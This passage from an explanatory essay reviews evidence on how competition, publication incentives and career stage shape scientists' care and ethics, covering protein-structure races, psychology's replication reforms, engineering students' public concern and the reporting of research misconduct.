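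Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment about an imaginary project, which avoids the problem of difficulty. They randomly told some scientists that the chance of a rival working on the same project was below 10%, and others that it was above 90%. Among 309 structural biologists, those told a rival was likely expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks before submitting, scoring 3.4% lower on a list of six. The clearest drops were in running additional supporting experiments and in proofreading.

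Oddly, the scientists cut their time by a third but hardly any of their checks. They may have planned to work harder or to do each check less thoroughly. They may also have been reluctant to admit in a survey that they would skip one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that competition makes scientists hurry, but weaker evidence about how much less careful they become. It also suggests that the pattern is not limited to proteins, since a likely rival reduced the planned checks in nearly all the fields surveyed, which ranged from ecology to optics to social psychology. More than 8,000 researchers answered, but only about 9% of those invited gave usable replies, and they may not be typical.

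No test is conclusive on its own, but the tests have different weaknesses and their results agree in direction. Competition probably explains at least half of the 0.7 gap, and unmeasured difficulty may explain the rest.

### What coming second costs, and what scientists fear

In the model, how much teams rush depends on how much the runner-up loses. Theorists have often assumed that the winner takes everything. *Scooped!* tested this assumption on 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, both teams had already deposited their structures, so the loser would probably have been first if the other team had not existed.

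Hill and Stein found that the losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners over five years, or about 44% of each pair's total. Losing teams were only slightly less likely to publish, but about 20% less likely to publish in one of the ten leading journals. The winners were hard to predict, and adjusting for the teams' records barely changed the results, so stronger teams winning more often probably explains little of the penalty.

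Most of the penalty comes from where the losing paper appears. Among races in which both teams published, Hill and Stein found that the difference in citations fell to 4% when they compared papers within the same journal. Leading journals seldom accepted a paper that had been scooped before submission. Their editors therefore have a good deal of control over the penalty for being second. Some journals, including *eLife* and the PLoS titles, now offer to publish scooped work, as Springer Nature Communities' *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* describes.

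Scientists expect coming second to be far worse than it is. In 2019 Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project:

| | What scientists expected | What happened in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

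The survey described an atypical case, an unusually good project that lost early. Among the most comparable real projects, the chance of losing was 8% rather than 3%, but the other two figures were even more reassuring than those in the table. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill said in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025).

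In the invented example, a team should rush if the loser keeps less than about 46% of the value. Scientists who expect to lose 59% of their citations expect to keep 41%, so they would rush. Losers actually keep 79%, well above that threshold, so waiting would be the better choice. Exaggerated fear of losing can thus cause rushing that the real rewards don't justify, and publishing the true figures might reduce it with very little effort.

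There are two reasons not to dismiss the fear entirely. First, the 3% figure covers only the last few months before publication, and it describes scientists who may already have hurried to reach that point. A team that spent another six months on its crystals would face a greater risk. Second, scientists on losing teams also received 20% fewer citations to their other work over the next five years. The loss was 34% for novices, who had published for seven years or less, and 16% for veterans. Novices who lost were also 12% less likely to publish anything further in the biomedical literature. So junior scientists, who do much of the laboratory work, have more to fear from a delay than their supervisors do.

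Prestige also affects who gets the credit. A laboratory with a strong reputation received 65% of the pair's citations when it beat a lesser-known one, but the lesser-known laboratory received only 46% when it came first. The priority rule is therefore less strict in practice than in theory, and a famous laboratory risks less by waiting than an obscure one does.

### The price of speed, and its benefits

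Other scientists can improve on a poor structure, but this usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Hill and Stein found that later deposits of the same proteins eventually recovered about 75% of the quality lost to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1.

Hill and Stein estimated the cost by multiplying the number of repeat deposits since 1971 by $120,000, the approximate price of solving a structure. The total was $2.3 billion when they counted only repeats that were better in every part, and $6.6 billion when they counted all repeats. Varying the price per structure widened the range to $1.5–8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

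The upper figures are probably too high because they include repeats that racing didn't cause. Scientists also solve a protein again to confirm a result or to see it attached to a different molecule. A second team can also save effort by starting from the first team's model. Hill and Stein offer the estimate only as an order of magnitude, but even the low end is a lot of money for one field to spend on repeated work.

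Speed also benefits society. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a quick structure of the virus's spike protein helped people design vaccines, and a perfect one two years later would have been much less useful. Early publication also helps the teams that lose the race. In *Scooped!*, teams that learned of their defeat before they had finished took 1.4 years longer than teams that learned afterwards, and they tended to add more proteins and to say more about how the protein worked. Some of the apparent waste is therefore work by a second team that has moved on to a new question.

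These benefits justify only some of the hurry. In the model, an emergency raises r, the loss from delay, so both the scientist and society would want to publish sooner. The race adds further haste, which benefits only the team that wins. Results can also come quickly without a race. The structural-genomics groups deposited their structures about a year sooner than other laboratories on average, partly because their proteins were simpler and partly because they seldom stopped to write a paper. Hill and Stein decline to say how much competition would be best, since competition may also make scientists work harder and attract talented people.

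### A norm that once stopped the race

Structural biologists used to have a norm that dealt with the problem. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others were expected to keep their "hands off" and let it finish. Teams could still compete to grow the crystals, an uncertain step where several attempts improve the chance that somebody succeeds, but the successful team could then take its time. In the model, the norm sets g to zero once the crystals exist, which removes the extra haste completely. However, a slow or incompetent team could hold up work on an important protein for years, which the model leaves out.

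The hands-off norm worked while the field was small. As more scientists entered and fewer unsolved structures remained, the norm became too hard to enforce, and structural biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on. Unlike the 1974 pause in genetic engineering, the norm had no end date, and it depended entirely on the opinion of colleagues.

The earlier invented example shows what the field lost. Suppose the loser keeps only 30%, but rivals also take the full 12 months, so a team that waits has a 50% risk of losing rather than 80%. Waiting is now worth 65, while rushing would be worth at most 60 even if it were certain to win. So a team that trusts its rivals to wait does best by waiting too.

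### From poor structures to accidents

Safety checks, like quality checks, take time that a rival could use. Scientists who drop supporting experiments under pressure will probably be tempted to shorten hazard tests too. However, Hill and Stein did not measure safety in either of their studies, and the differences between the two kinds of check mostly make a race more dangerous.

The most important difference is that a poor structure can be redone, whereas a death or the escape of a germ is irreversible. The billions that structural biologists spent on repeat work recovered most of the lost quality, but there may be no comparable remedy after a serious accident. The average level of care also matters less for preventing accidents, because one careless laboratory can cause one however careful the rest are. A field can manage with many mediocre structures if a few teams later do the job well.

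Colleagues can also see poor quality more easily than poor safety, because the archive displays each structure's quality scores. Teams still rushed, which suggests that the peer scrutiny Merton relied on is not always enough. This evidence is limited, because most of the structures date from before 2013, when the archive introduced its automatic quality reports.

Finally, a scientist who publishes a poor structure bears part of the loss, because the result is worth less. An accident may mainly harm strangers. Hill and Stein's model leaves out this kind of harm, but some models of races between AI companies include it. Suppose that rushing in the invented example also brings a 2% chance of an accident that would do 1,000 of harm to outsiders, an expected harm of 20. If the loser keeps 30%, rushing is still worth 55.8 to the team and waiting 44, so the team rushes. Waiting becomes better for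 the team only if lawsuits, lost grants or disgrace make it bear about three-fifths of the expected harm.

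## Psychology: how careful methods came to earn credit

Structural biologists hurry because they fear a rival. In psychology, careless methods could spread even without a race, because journals preferred positive results, meaning findings that support the hypothesis being tested. Since 2011, psychologists have changed part of this system, and some careful practices that used to leave a researcher with fewer publications now help researchers get published.

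### The old reward for surprising results

In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the field's leading journals, published experiments by Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist, in which university students apparently sensed future events. Bem used standard methods, and if those methods could support precognition, psychologists had reason to doubt other findings based on them. But *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) notes that the journal would not publish failed replications (repeats of a study with new data) of work it had printed.

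According to *Registered Reports* (Nosek and Lakens, 2014), editors and reviewers at other journals also often recommended against publishing negative results, and researchers had little incentive to run replications. Many psychologists whose hypotheses failed didn't write up the study. Under Merton's norm of organized skepticism, psychologists were supposed to check one another's work, but checking earned little prestige, and by one estimate they replicated less than 1% of psychological research.

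### How poor methods spread when nobody cheats

Smaldino and McElreath argue that poor methods persist through something like natural selection. Laboratories differ in their methods, and some methods produce more papers. Students from productive laboratories are more likely to get jobs, and they bring their supervisors' habits with them. Over time, the methods that produce more papers become dominant, even if every researcher is honest and nobody changes their methods to get ahead.

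The model has 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory puts some level of effort, e, into rigour, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort slows it down, so its chance of starting a new study in each round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Its power, W, is the probability that it detects an effect that is really there. Its false positive rate, the probability that it "finds" an effect that isn't there, is

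α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

so effort reduces false alarms. Journals in the model publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round an old laboratory closes. The most successful of ten laboratories picked at random then founds a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes.

These figures follow from the formulas when power is 80%:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are wrong |
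|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes more than eight times as much as the most careful one. In the simulations, effort therefore fell steadily from its starting value of 75, and the share of false findings rose.

Replication slowed the collapse of effort in Smaldino and McElreath's model but did not prevent it, even when half of all studies were replications. Journals in the model published every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit the paper had earned. Careful laboratories could do better on average under these rules, but a few careless ones always escaped detection by luck and had the longest publication lists. The top performers trained the most successors, so these lucky careless laboratories shaped the next generation.

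If most organisations that skip a safety precaution get away with it, many of the most successful ones at any moment may have skipped it, and others will copy them. Harsh penalties after an accident won't necessarily prevent this.

The empirical evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. Psychologists have known since at least 1962 that their studies are often too small. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. They found that the average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and that this had not improved over the period.

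Decline is not inevitable, however. In the model in *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020), laboratories can also spend effort on theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Selection could then favour better science. Smaldino and McElreath themselves accept that careers seldom depend on publication counts alone, and that a field can offset the pressure if it values quality highly enough.

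### The replication of 100 studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) was the most influential test of the published record. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three prominent journals. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, and recruited enough participants to have a good chance of detecting the reported effects.

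Of the original studies, 97 had reported positive results. When these were repeated, only 35 (36%) gave a statistically significant result in the same direction (by convention, one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time). If every original effect had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have succeeded. The average effect also fell by half, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20. In social psychology, 25% of findings replicated, compared with 50% in cognitive psychology.

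A replication can fail even when the original finding is right, because the second team may have been unlucky or changed something that mattered. Other measures of success gave rates between 39% and 68%. But in a field where nearly every published study supports its hypothesis, the replication rate should have been much higher than any of these figures.

The Open Science Collaboration also found that surprising results were somewhat less likely to replicate, while the original team's experience and expertise made almost no difference. Surprise was one of the qualities that had made a result attractive to journals, yet it was also a modest sign that the result might be wrong.

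### Changing what a careful study earns

*Preregistration* means recording hypotheses and planned analyses, with a date, before seeing the data. Suppose a treatment does nothing and a psychologist measures five unrelated outcomes. The probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A psychologist who reports only that outcome appears to have made a discovery. Naming a single outcome in advance reduces the risk to 5%. Researchers can still explore their data afterwards, but readers can tell which analyses they planned.

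Preregistration does not, however, help a psychologist when journals reject a careful study because it found no effect. With *Registered Reports*, authors send a journal their question and methods, reviewers suggest improvements, and the editor decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. A null result is then as publishable as a positive one. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careless researchers succeed largely because their false positives get published, and this format removes that advantage.

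The results look very different. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in 71 Registered Reports with the first in 152 ordinary psychology papers:

| | Number of papers | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary papers | 152 | 96% |
| Registered Reports | 71 | 44% |

The 96% is hard to explain by psychologists being good at guessing which hypotheses are true. Even if every hypothesis were true, their studies would need 96% power to reach it. Scheel and colleagues consider less selective publication and fewer false positives a plausible explanation for the gap. Part of the gap may instead arise because psychologists prefer the format for replications or for hypotheses they doubt. Still, the gap is 52 percentage points, so the format itself could have a large effect.

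Data sharing lets other researchers check the calculations and makes errors easier to find. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a programme that examined social and behavioural papers published from 2009 to 2018. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Independent analysts got at least approximately the reported result for 91% of papers when both data and code had been shared, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Sharing may not cause all of that difference, because careful authors may be more willing to share. Many journals have tightened their data-sharing rules since those papers were published, and some now check the calculations before publication.

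Psychologists have changed what gets published more than who gets hired, because hiring criteria are harder to change. According to figures cited by Smaldino and McElreath, evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research agency, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. One American scientist wrote of serving on search committees, "I don't remember anybody looking at anybody's papers." The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which a group of editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks institutions to judge the research itself rather than the journal it appeared in. Signing such a declaration is easy, but reading the work of 200 applicants takes weeks, and counting publications remains the quickest way to shorten the list.

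### Students and established authors approve equally

If reform were a movement of young researchers against their seniors, doctoral students should support it more than senior researchers do. Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, tested this in psychology, economics, political science and sociology. They surveyed doctoral students at highly ranked North American departments and authors from the most cited journals in 2018 and 2020. They paid participants up to $100, and 3,257 people (53%) responded.

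Students and published authors approved of the new practices equally. Overall, 88% supported posting data or code online and 58% supported preregistration, but only 52% had ever posted data or code and 25% had ever preregistered a study. Published authors were more likely than students to have used these practices, probably because they had had more opportunities. Supporters of a practice were also more likely than sceptics to have used it.

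Ferguson and colleagues also asked when people had first used each practice. This helps because equal approval in one survey could hide a career-stage effect and a generation effect that cancel out. Among 782 scholars who had earned their doctorates by 2009, the share who had ever shared data, code or study materials, or had preregistered a study, rose from 49% in 2010 to 87% in 2020. Since these were the same people throughout, the rise came from established researchers changing their habits in mid-career, not from new recruits replacing old sceptics.

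The 87% overstates the change in daily practice, since posting a single dataset counts. The dates also depend on respondents' memories. But the reports of use were fairly reliable. When Ferguson and colleagues searched public websites, they confirmed 91% of economists' answers and 75–80% of psychologists'.

Respondents underestimated how many colleagues used the practices and how many approved of them. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because respondents were estimating for their whole discipline while the survey covered its more successful members. If the rest is real, it matters a great deal, because researchers who favour preregistration may hold back if they wrongly believe their colleagues don't care. Ferguson and colleagues suggest making the practices more visible, for example with the badges that some journals put on papers with open data. Such information could change behaviour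 without changing anybody's values, as could Hill and Stein's figures on how much researchers actually lose by being scooped.

### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. If norms change the same way, reformers can do little but wait.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify the small subfields each had worked in, and compared these with the subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

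After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The newcomers' papers drew on more recent ideas and were especially likely to be influential, with the number in the top 1% by citations rising by about 38%.

This partly supports Planck, but the newcomers were mostly scientists from other subfields, many of them experienced, rather than the young. The stars had not been keeping them out by controlling funding or publication, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a panel that reviewed NIH grant applications and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, because the effect was concentrated in the subfields of the most accomplished stars. Entry was also weaker where the star's collaborators held influential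 positions, although much of that evidence is only suggestive.

Deaths changed the direction of research, but Azoulay and colleagues did not study standards of conduct. They also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently. Earlier studies had found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept major new theories. In the social sciences, the scholars trained before 2010 took up open practices within a decade, well before most of them could have retired. Planck's saying is therefore a poor guide to how norms change. The finding about deterrence may be more useful, because it suggests that an eminent person can discourage dissent without trying. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter used the same kind of standing to make caution respectable.

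### Young researchers, journals or funders?

No study has separated the contributions of these groups, but the evidence is strongest for journals. Only a journal can accept a paper before the results are known. A journal can also require all its authors to share data, so that none is at a disadvantage to a less open rival. Posting data or code is nearly universal among the economists and political scientists in Ferguson and colleagues' survey, and leading journals in those disciplines were early to require it. Conferences hold similar power in AI research.

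Editors are usually researchers themselves, and they were responding to evidence that other researchers had gathered, often as volunteers. The Center for Open Science, founded in 2013, made the new practices easier by running a free website where anyone can register a plan or post data.

Young researchers were an important part of this movement, but youth alone does not lead someone to adopt its methods. *The struggle to make transparency mainstream* (Brohmer and Hoffmann, 2025) examined 379 studies in 91 doctoral theses from two German-speaking psychology departments. Open practices became only modestly more common between 2018 and 2022, and the department where they were better established did not differ significantly from the other. Students' own attitudes, and whether they felt able to use the practices, seemed to matter more than what they thought others expected. Two departments provide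 only weak evidence about psychology as a whole, but the results suggest that students need time and training as well as approval.

Funders' role is less clear. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for SCORE, which helped measure the problem. But Smaldino and McElreath point out that funders often expect published papers in return, which can push researchers back towards quantity.

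### The critics, and a prominent retraction

Some psychologists objected to how reformers treated other researchers. In 2016 Susan Fiske, a Princeton social psychologist and former president of the Association for Psychological Science, drafted a column condemning personal attacks on researchers in blogs and social media. The draft used the phrase "methodological terrorism", which did not appear in the published version. Reformers replied that they had turned to blogs because journals would not print criticism.

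Both sides had a point. A professional norm needs some blame for people who break it, and a field that treats every public correction as an insult will correct few errors. But many of the psychologists under attack had used methods that their teachers and reviewers approved of. If Smaldino and McElreath are right that poor methods spread without bad intentions, shaming individuals is unfair and unlikely to work. It could also make people hide their mistakes, a familiar danger in safety work.

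Another worry is that researchers will preregister for show. Ferguson and colleagues note that plans vary widely in quality, and a vague plan leaves a researcher free to choose among analyses after seeing the data. The more credit preregistration brings, the more tempted researchers are to seek the label without committing to specific analyses.

The most embarrassing example came from leading reformers, including Brian Nosek, who had helped lead the replication of 100 studies. In *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reported that rigorous methods could produce findings that replicate at a high rate. Four laboratories had spent six years discovering and replicating 16 new findings with large samples and preregistration, according to Neuroscience News. Protzko and colleagues argued that their success justified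 confidence in these methods.

Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, challenged the paper. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted it in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months, as Jessica Hullman (2024) recounts in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the paper had said they were preregistered. The notice also says the team had misstated what the project was designed to test and had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data.

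The retraction removes one prominent piece of evidence that preregistration and large samples work, though it doesn't show that they fail. It also shows that expert reviewers can accept a false claim of preregistration. As in the insulin race, outsiders could challenge the claim because there were supposed to be dated records to check.

### Where reform stands in 2026

Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, still think research quality across psychology needs improvement, and they blame journals that choose papers by their results. The largest recent test also suggests a need for improvement. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, part of SCORE, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate claims from 164 papers and succeeded for 49%. The rate was also 49% for the 58 psychology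 papers. The typical effect in the replications was less than half its original size.

That looks better than the 36% reported in 2015, but the two projects drew on different journals and kinds of study, so the difference does not measure progress. Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend by year of publication. Their sample also ends in 2018, before many journals had tightened their rules and while Registered Reports were still rare. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications and also campaigns for reform, says only that more recent work might prove more reliable. Psychologists have good evidence that Registered Reports contain far more negative results and that open practices have spread. They cannot be sure that findings have become more trustworthy until someone repeats the studies in a similarly broad sample of newer papers.

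## How concern for the public changes from student to senior scientist

In a survey by Ferguson and colleagues, doctoral students and established authors approved equally of open practices. But objecting to a supervisor's or an employer's work can put a career at risk, which posting a dataset rarely does. Researchers' concern about harm and their freedom to act on it may both change over a career, and most surveys measure only one of the two.

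### Engineering students became less concerned during their degrees

An American code of ethics requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public". In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) studied whether students come to believe this. She followed 245 students who began engineering degrees in 2003 at MIT, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith College (a women's college) and Olin College (which teaches only engineering).

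The students answered web surveys once a year for four years. Cech analysed only those who stayed in engineering, so the results should reflect changes of mind rather than the most concerned students leaving. In three questions, students rated how important something was to a successful career. A fourth measure, social consciousness, was the average importance they personally placed on improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need.

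| Measure | Scale | First year | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 1–5 | 4.31 | 4.19 (third year) | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 1–5 | 4.39 | 3.94 (third year) | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 1–5 | 4.28 | 3.55 (third year) | −0.73 |
| Social consciousness | 1–4 | 2.90 | 2.72 (fourth year) | −0.18 |

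All four averages fell. The rating for professional and ethical responsibilities, the item closest to a safety-first norm, fell only slightly and stayed above 4 out of 5. The largest drop was in understanding how people use machines. Some of that drop may be realistic, since a student who specialises in chemical processes may decide that she will never design a product for people to handle.

The first three questions also measured what students thought their profession rewards, rather than what they valued themselves. Cech's combined score for those three fell by about 12% of its scale's range, compared with about 6% for social consciousness, so students' views of what makes an engineer successful changed more than their own values did.

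Eighteen months after graduation, those who had taken engineering jobs were still less concerned about public welfare on all four measures than they had been as first-year students. This finding comes from a further survey described in *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), a National Society of Professional Engineers interview with Cech, whose later analysis covered more than 300 students. Eighteen months is a short time, and Cech said she would like to know what happens to people who stay in the workforce longer.

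### Did the courses cause the decline?

Cech thinks that what engineering programmes emphasise affects students' concern for the public. In the 2010 paper, students rated how important ethical and social issues, a broad education and public policy were to their programmes. The average rating fell from 2.94 out of 4 in the first year to 2.82 in the third, while foundations in maths and science scored about 3.7. Students who saw more emphasis on ethics and society in their first year kept more of their concern later. Cech's journal article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, also links students' commitment to public welfare directly to what their programmes emphasised.

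Cech's data can't establish her claim that the relationship is causal, because students who already care about ethics may notice more of it in lectures. Perceived emphasis, college and gender together explained only about 6% of the variation in how much students' social consciousness changed. Cech surveyed only engineers, so her data can't show whether students in other fields, such as history, lose interest in improving society at the same rate.

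In the NSPE interview she offered a broader explanation, which is that three beliefs common among engineers push public welfare aside:

- Engineers can and should keep technical work separate from politics and culture. Teachers therefore leave such matters to an ethics class that might meet once a week.
- Technical and social skills are separate things, and the technical ones are worth far more.
- Society rewards talent and effort fairly. If poverty is the fault of the poor, it is hard to see why an engineer should do anything about it.

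None of the four measures tests this interpretation directly, but it does explain how well-meaning people could neglect the public. Cech described a laboratory developing software to teach autistic children to recognise facial expressions. A visiting high-school student pointed out that it didn't work on black people. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to try it on darker skin. Cech wants teachers to put questions about public welfare into ordinary homework and exams and to grade the answers, which would make the subject count towards students' degrees.

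Researchers do not yet know whether the decline occurs elsewhere. In *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, Wilson and Bowen (2025) describe a plan to ask engineering students at five California State University campuses Cech's questions every year from autumn 2025. About half of the university's undergraduates receive federal grants for students from low-income families, and about a fifth of its students are white. Earlier research suggests that students of colour in science and engineering care more than white students about giving back to their communities, so they might not follow the trend. Students who entered in 2025 will not reach their fourth year until 2028–29.

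Wilson and Bowen will also ask about military contractors, whose presence varies between the campuses. At Long Beach, representatives of three contractors hold 7 of the 36 seats on the engineering dean's advisory council, while San Francisco State has no current public partnership with any. If concern falls faster at Long Beach, employers' influence on campus could be one reason. Comparing the Californians with Cech's students will be harder, because the two groups differ in income and ethnicity and started their degrees more than twenty years apart.

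### Computer science students applied despite their doubts

Students looking for a first job must weigh their concerns against things they want. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Most of their results come from the 90 of 129 respondents who were in their final year or had just graduated. Of those 90, 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

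Respondents ranked pay highest of six named job considerations, with an average rank of 2.3. Professional development, work-life balance and location followed at 3.3 to 3.5, then workplace culture at 4.1. Ethical concerns came last, at 5.0. Someone could rank ethical concerns last and still care about them, but 48% of respondents said they had no concern at all about military use of their work.

Abdalla and colleagues then matched each person's concerns with the companies on their list. Someone who objected to military work but had applied to Amazon, for example, read about such contracts and answered questions about the conflict. Only 55% of the people in this position said that they were now less likely to apply. The others reconciled their doubts with their applications in several ways:

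- About a fifth of those who would not change their decision said that the salary and the name on their CV mattered more.
- Another fifth said that it depended on the role, or that they needed to find out more. "If either directly developed arms I would feel differently," one wrote of two companies.
- A similar number thought that no large company was clean, or used other moral arguments.
- Some said that the employer would simply hire someone else, or that managers and lawmakers were responsible.

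Canadians wrote more often about desperation, and Americans about the size of the reward. One respondent was willing to take "internships from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless.

Respondents wrote these explanations after learning that their answers conflicted, so some may be rationalisations. Applying for a job also doesn't commit anyone to taking it. One respondent said that a company's cloud services for the military would not stop them from applying but would count when deciding whether to accept a job. The sample is small, and respondents volunteered through their departments, professors and online student forums, so the percentages may not hold for computer science students generally.

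A lack of ethics teaching is unlikely to be the reason. Nearly all the universities that supplied several respondents taught ethics, either in a separate compulsory course or within other courses, but they seldom taught students how to choose an employer. Abdalla and colleagues read syllabuses from the six universities with the most respondents and found only one that explicitly treated students as future workers with moral choices of their own.

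Respondents also thought their field cared less than they did. Thirty per cent were concerned about military use of their work, but only 17% thought this was the general view in computer science. For strong concern about invasions of privacy, the figures were 22% and 1%. The question exaggerates the gap, because respondents had to choose one answer to represent the whole field. A student who knew that a fifth of her colleagues were strongly concerned would still have had to choose something milder. Even so, when people hide their concerns, others with the same concerns find it harder to learn that they are not alone. One student who helped Abdalla and colleagues with the study asked not to be named, for fear that working on such a subject would damage their career.

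### Scientists profess one set of norms and see another

Working scientists also think better of themselves than of their colleagues. For *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries asked 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists with NIH funding how far they agreed with norms like Merton's, how far they followed them, and how far other scientists did. Most respondents subscribed to the norms, but on average they thought other scientists followed the counternorms more than the norms. Respondents who called their fields competitive saw more counternormative behaviour than those who called theirs cooperative.

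These answers are a poor measure of how scientists behave. In *Bounded research ethicality* (2024), researchers compared themselves with others in their field on a list of good practices that included avoiding harm to people, animals and the environment. They tended to rate themselves above their colleagues, and their own field above other fields. These ratings can't all be right, but even a mistaken belief about colleagues can weaken a norm.

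In *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007), 51 early- and mid-career scientists in focus groups blamed competition for strategic game-playing and a decline in open sharing. Ideals may also weaken with time. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, summarising Anderson's findings on NIH-funded researchers, reports that support for disinterestedness was high among early-career researchers in physics, mathematics and engineering and lower among those in mid-career. Experience may have made researchers more self-interested, or the less self-interested ones may have left.

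### Junior researchers admit to more questionable practices

Surveys of questionable research practices suggest that junior researchers cut more corners than senior ones. We would expect the opposite if idealism simply wore off. These practices fall between sound work and outright fraud, such as reporting only the analyses that worked or leaving out studies that disagree. They mostly harm other researchers rather than the public, but they show who becomes less careful under pressure.

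Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, surveyed 3,050 researchers, most of them in Europe, late in 2024. Respondents said how often they had used each of a list of practices over the previous three years, and how far researchers *should* follow Merton's norms:

| | Early career | Mid-career | Late career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used at least one questionable practice often or always | 37% | 31% | 22% |
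| Support for universalism (1–5) | 4.13 | 4.12 | 4.06 |
| Support for organized skepticism (1–5) | 4.68 | 4.71 | 4.74 |

The groups professed almost the same norms but reported different conduct. Early-career researchers also felt more pressure to publish and win funding, but Brooker's results suggest that pressure doesn't account for the whole difference. After adjustment for pressure, motives, norms and personality, the odds of reporting frequent use of these practices were still about a third lower for late-career researchers than for mid-career ones. Late-career researchers may do less of the hands-on analysis in which many of these practices occur, or they may be less willing to admit to them. The questions about norms were also fairly crude, so they could have missed real differences in values.

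A larger 2021 survey of 39,699 researchers found small differences in the same direction. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, late-career researchers scored 0.12 standard deviations below early-career ones on an index of questionable practices. Researchers on temporary contracts scored slightly above those with permanent posts. A collegial workplace without harmful pressure to publish was associated with fewer questionable practices, more strongly among early-career researchers than senior ones.

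Brooker recruited respondents from volunteers in the 2021 survey, so the two results are not fully independent. Earlier research was less consistent. A Dutch survey found that doctoral candidates and other junior researchers were more likely than postdocs and assistant professors to use at least one practice frequently, but average use did not differ significantly by rank.

The senior scientists' better record is a little surprising, because many of them trained before anyone warned students about such practices. It is also hard to reconcile with Smaldino and McElreath's model, in which careless laboratories outlast careful ones. If that process dominated, senior scientists should be the worst offenders. Perhaps some of them were, but stopped once they had permanent jobs.

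### Full professors report misconduct far more often

Seniority makes a larger difference when researchers see someone else break the rules. Horbach, Breit and colleagues (2020), in *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct*, surveyed staff at eight European universities in 2017. Of 1,126 participants, 194 described a case they had witnessed or heard about and what they had done:

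| | Reported the case | Talked to colleagues about it | Saw a constructive change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full professors | 67% | 7% | 34% |
| Associate professors | 37% | 11% | 23% |
| Postdocs | 35% | 35% | 22% |
| Doctoral students and teaching assistants | 39% | 29% | 17% |

Full professors reported cases more often than everyone else. Job security matters, since people in permanent posts reported 59% of cases and those in temporary posts 31%. But it can't be the only factor, because associate professors generally have more security than doctoral students yet reported no more often. Many associate professors still depend on more powerful colleagues for promotion, funding and good relations at work.

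Junior researchers who didn't report misconduct said they feared for their careers, expected managers to do nothing, or thought the offender was too powerful. Horbach told Chemistry World that many also didn't know how to make a complaint. One doctoral student had gone to the university's ombudsperson about an abusive supervisor who demanded undeserved authorship. She was met with disbelief, little happened, and she had reported nothing since. Her case suggests that a failed complaint early in a career can discourage a researcher from reporting misconduct, and that this reluctance may last even after it is safe to report.

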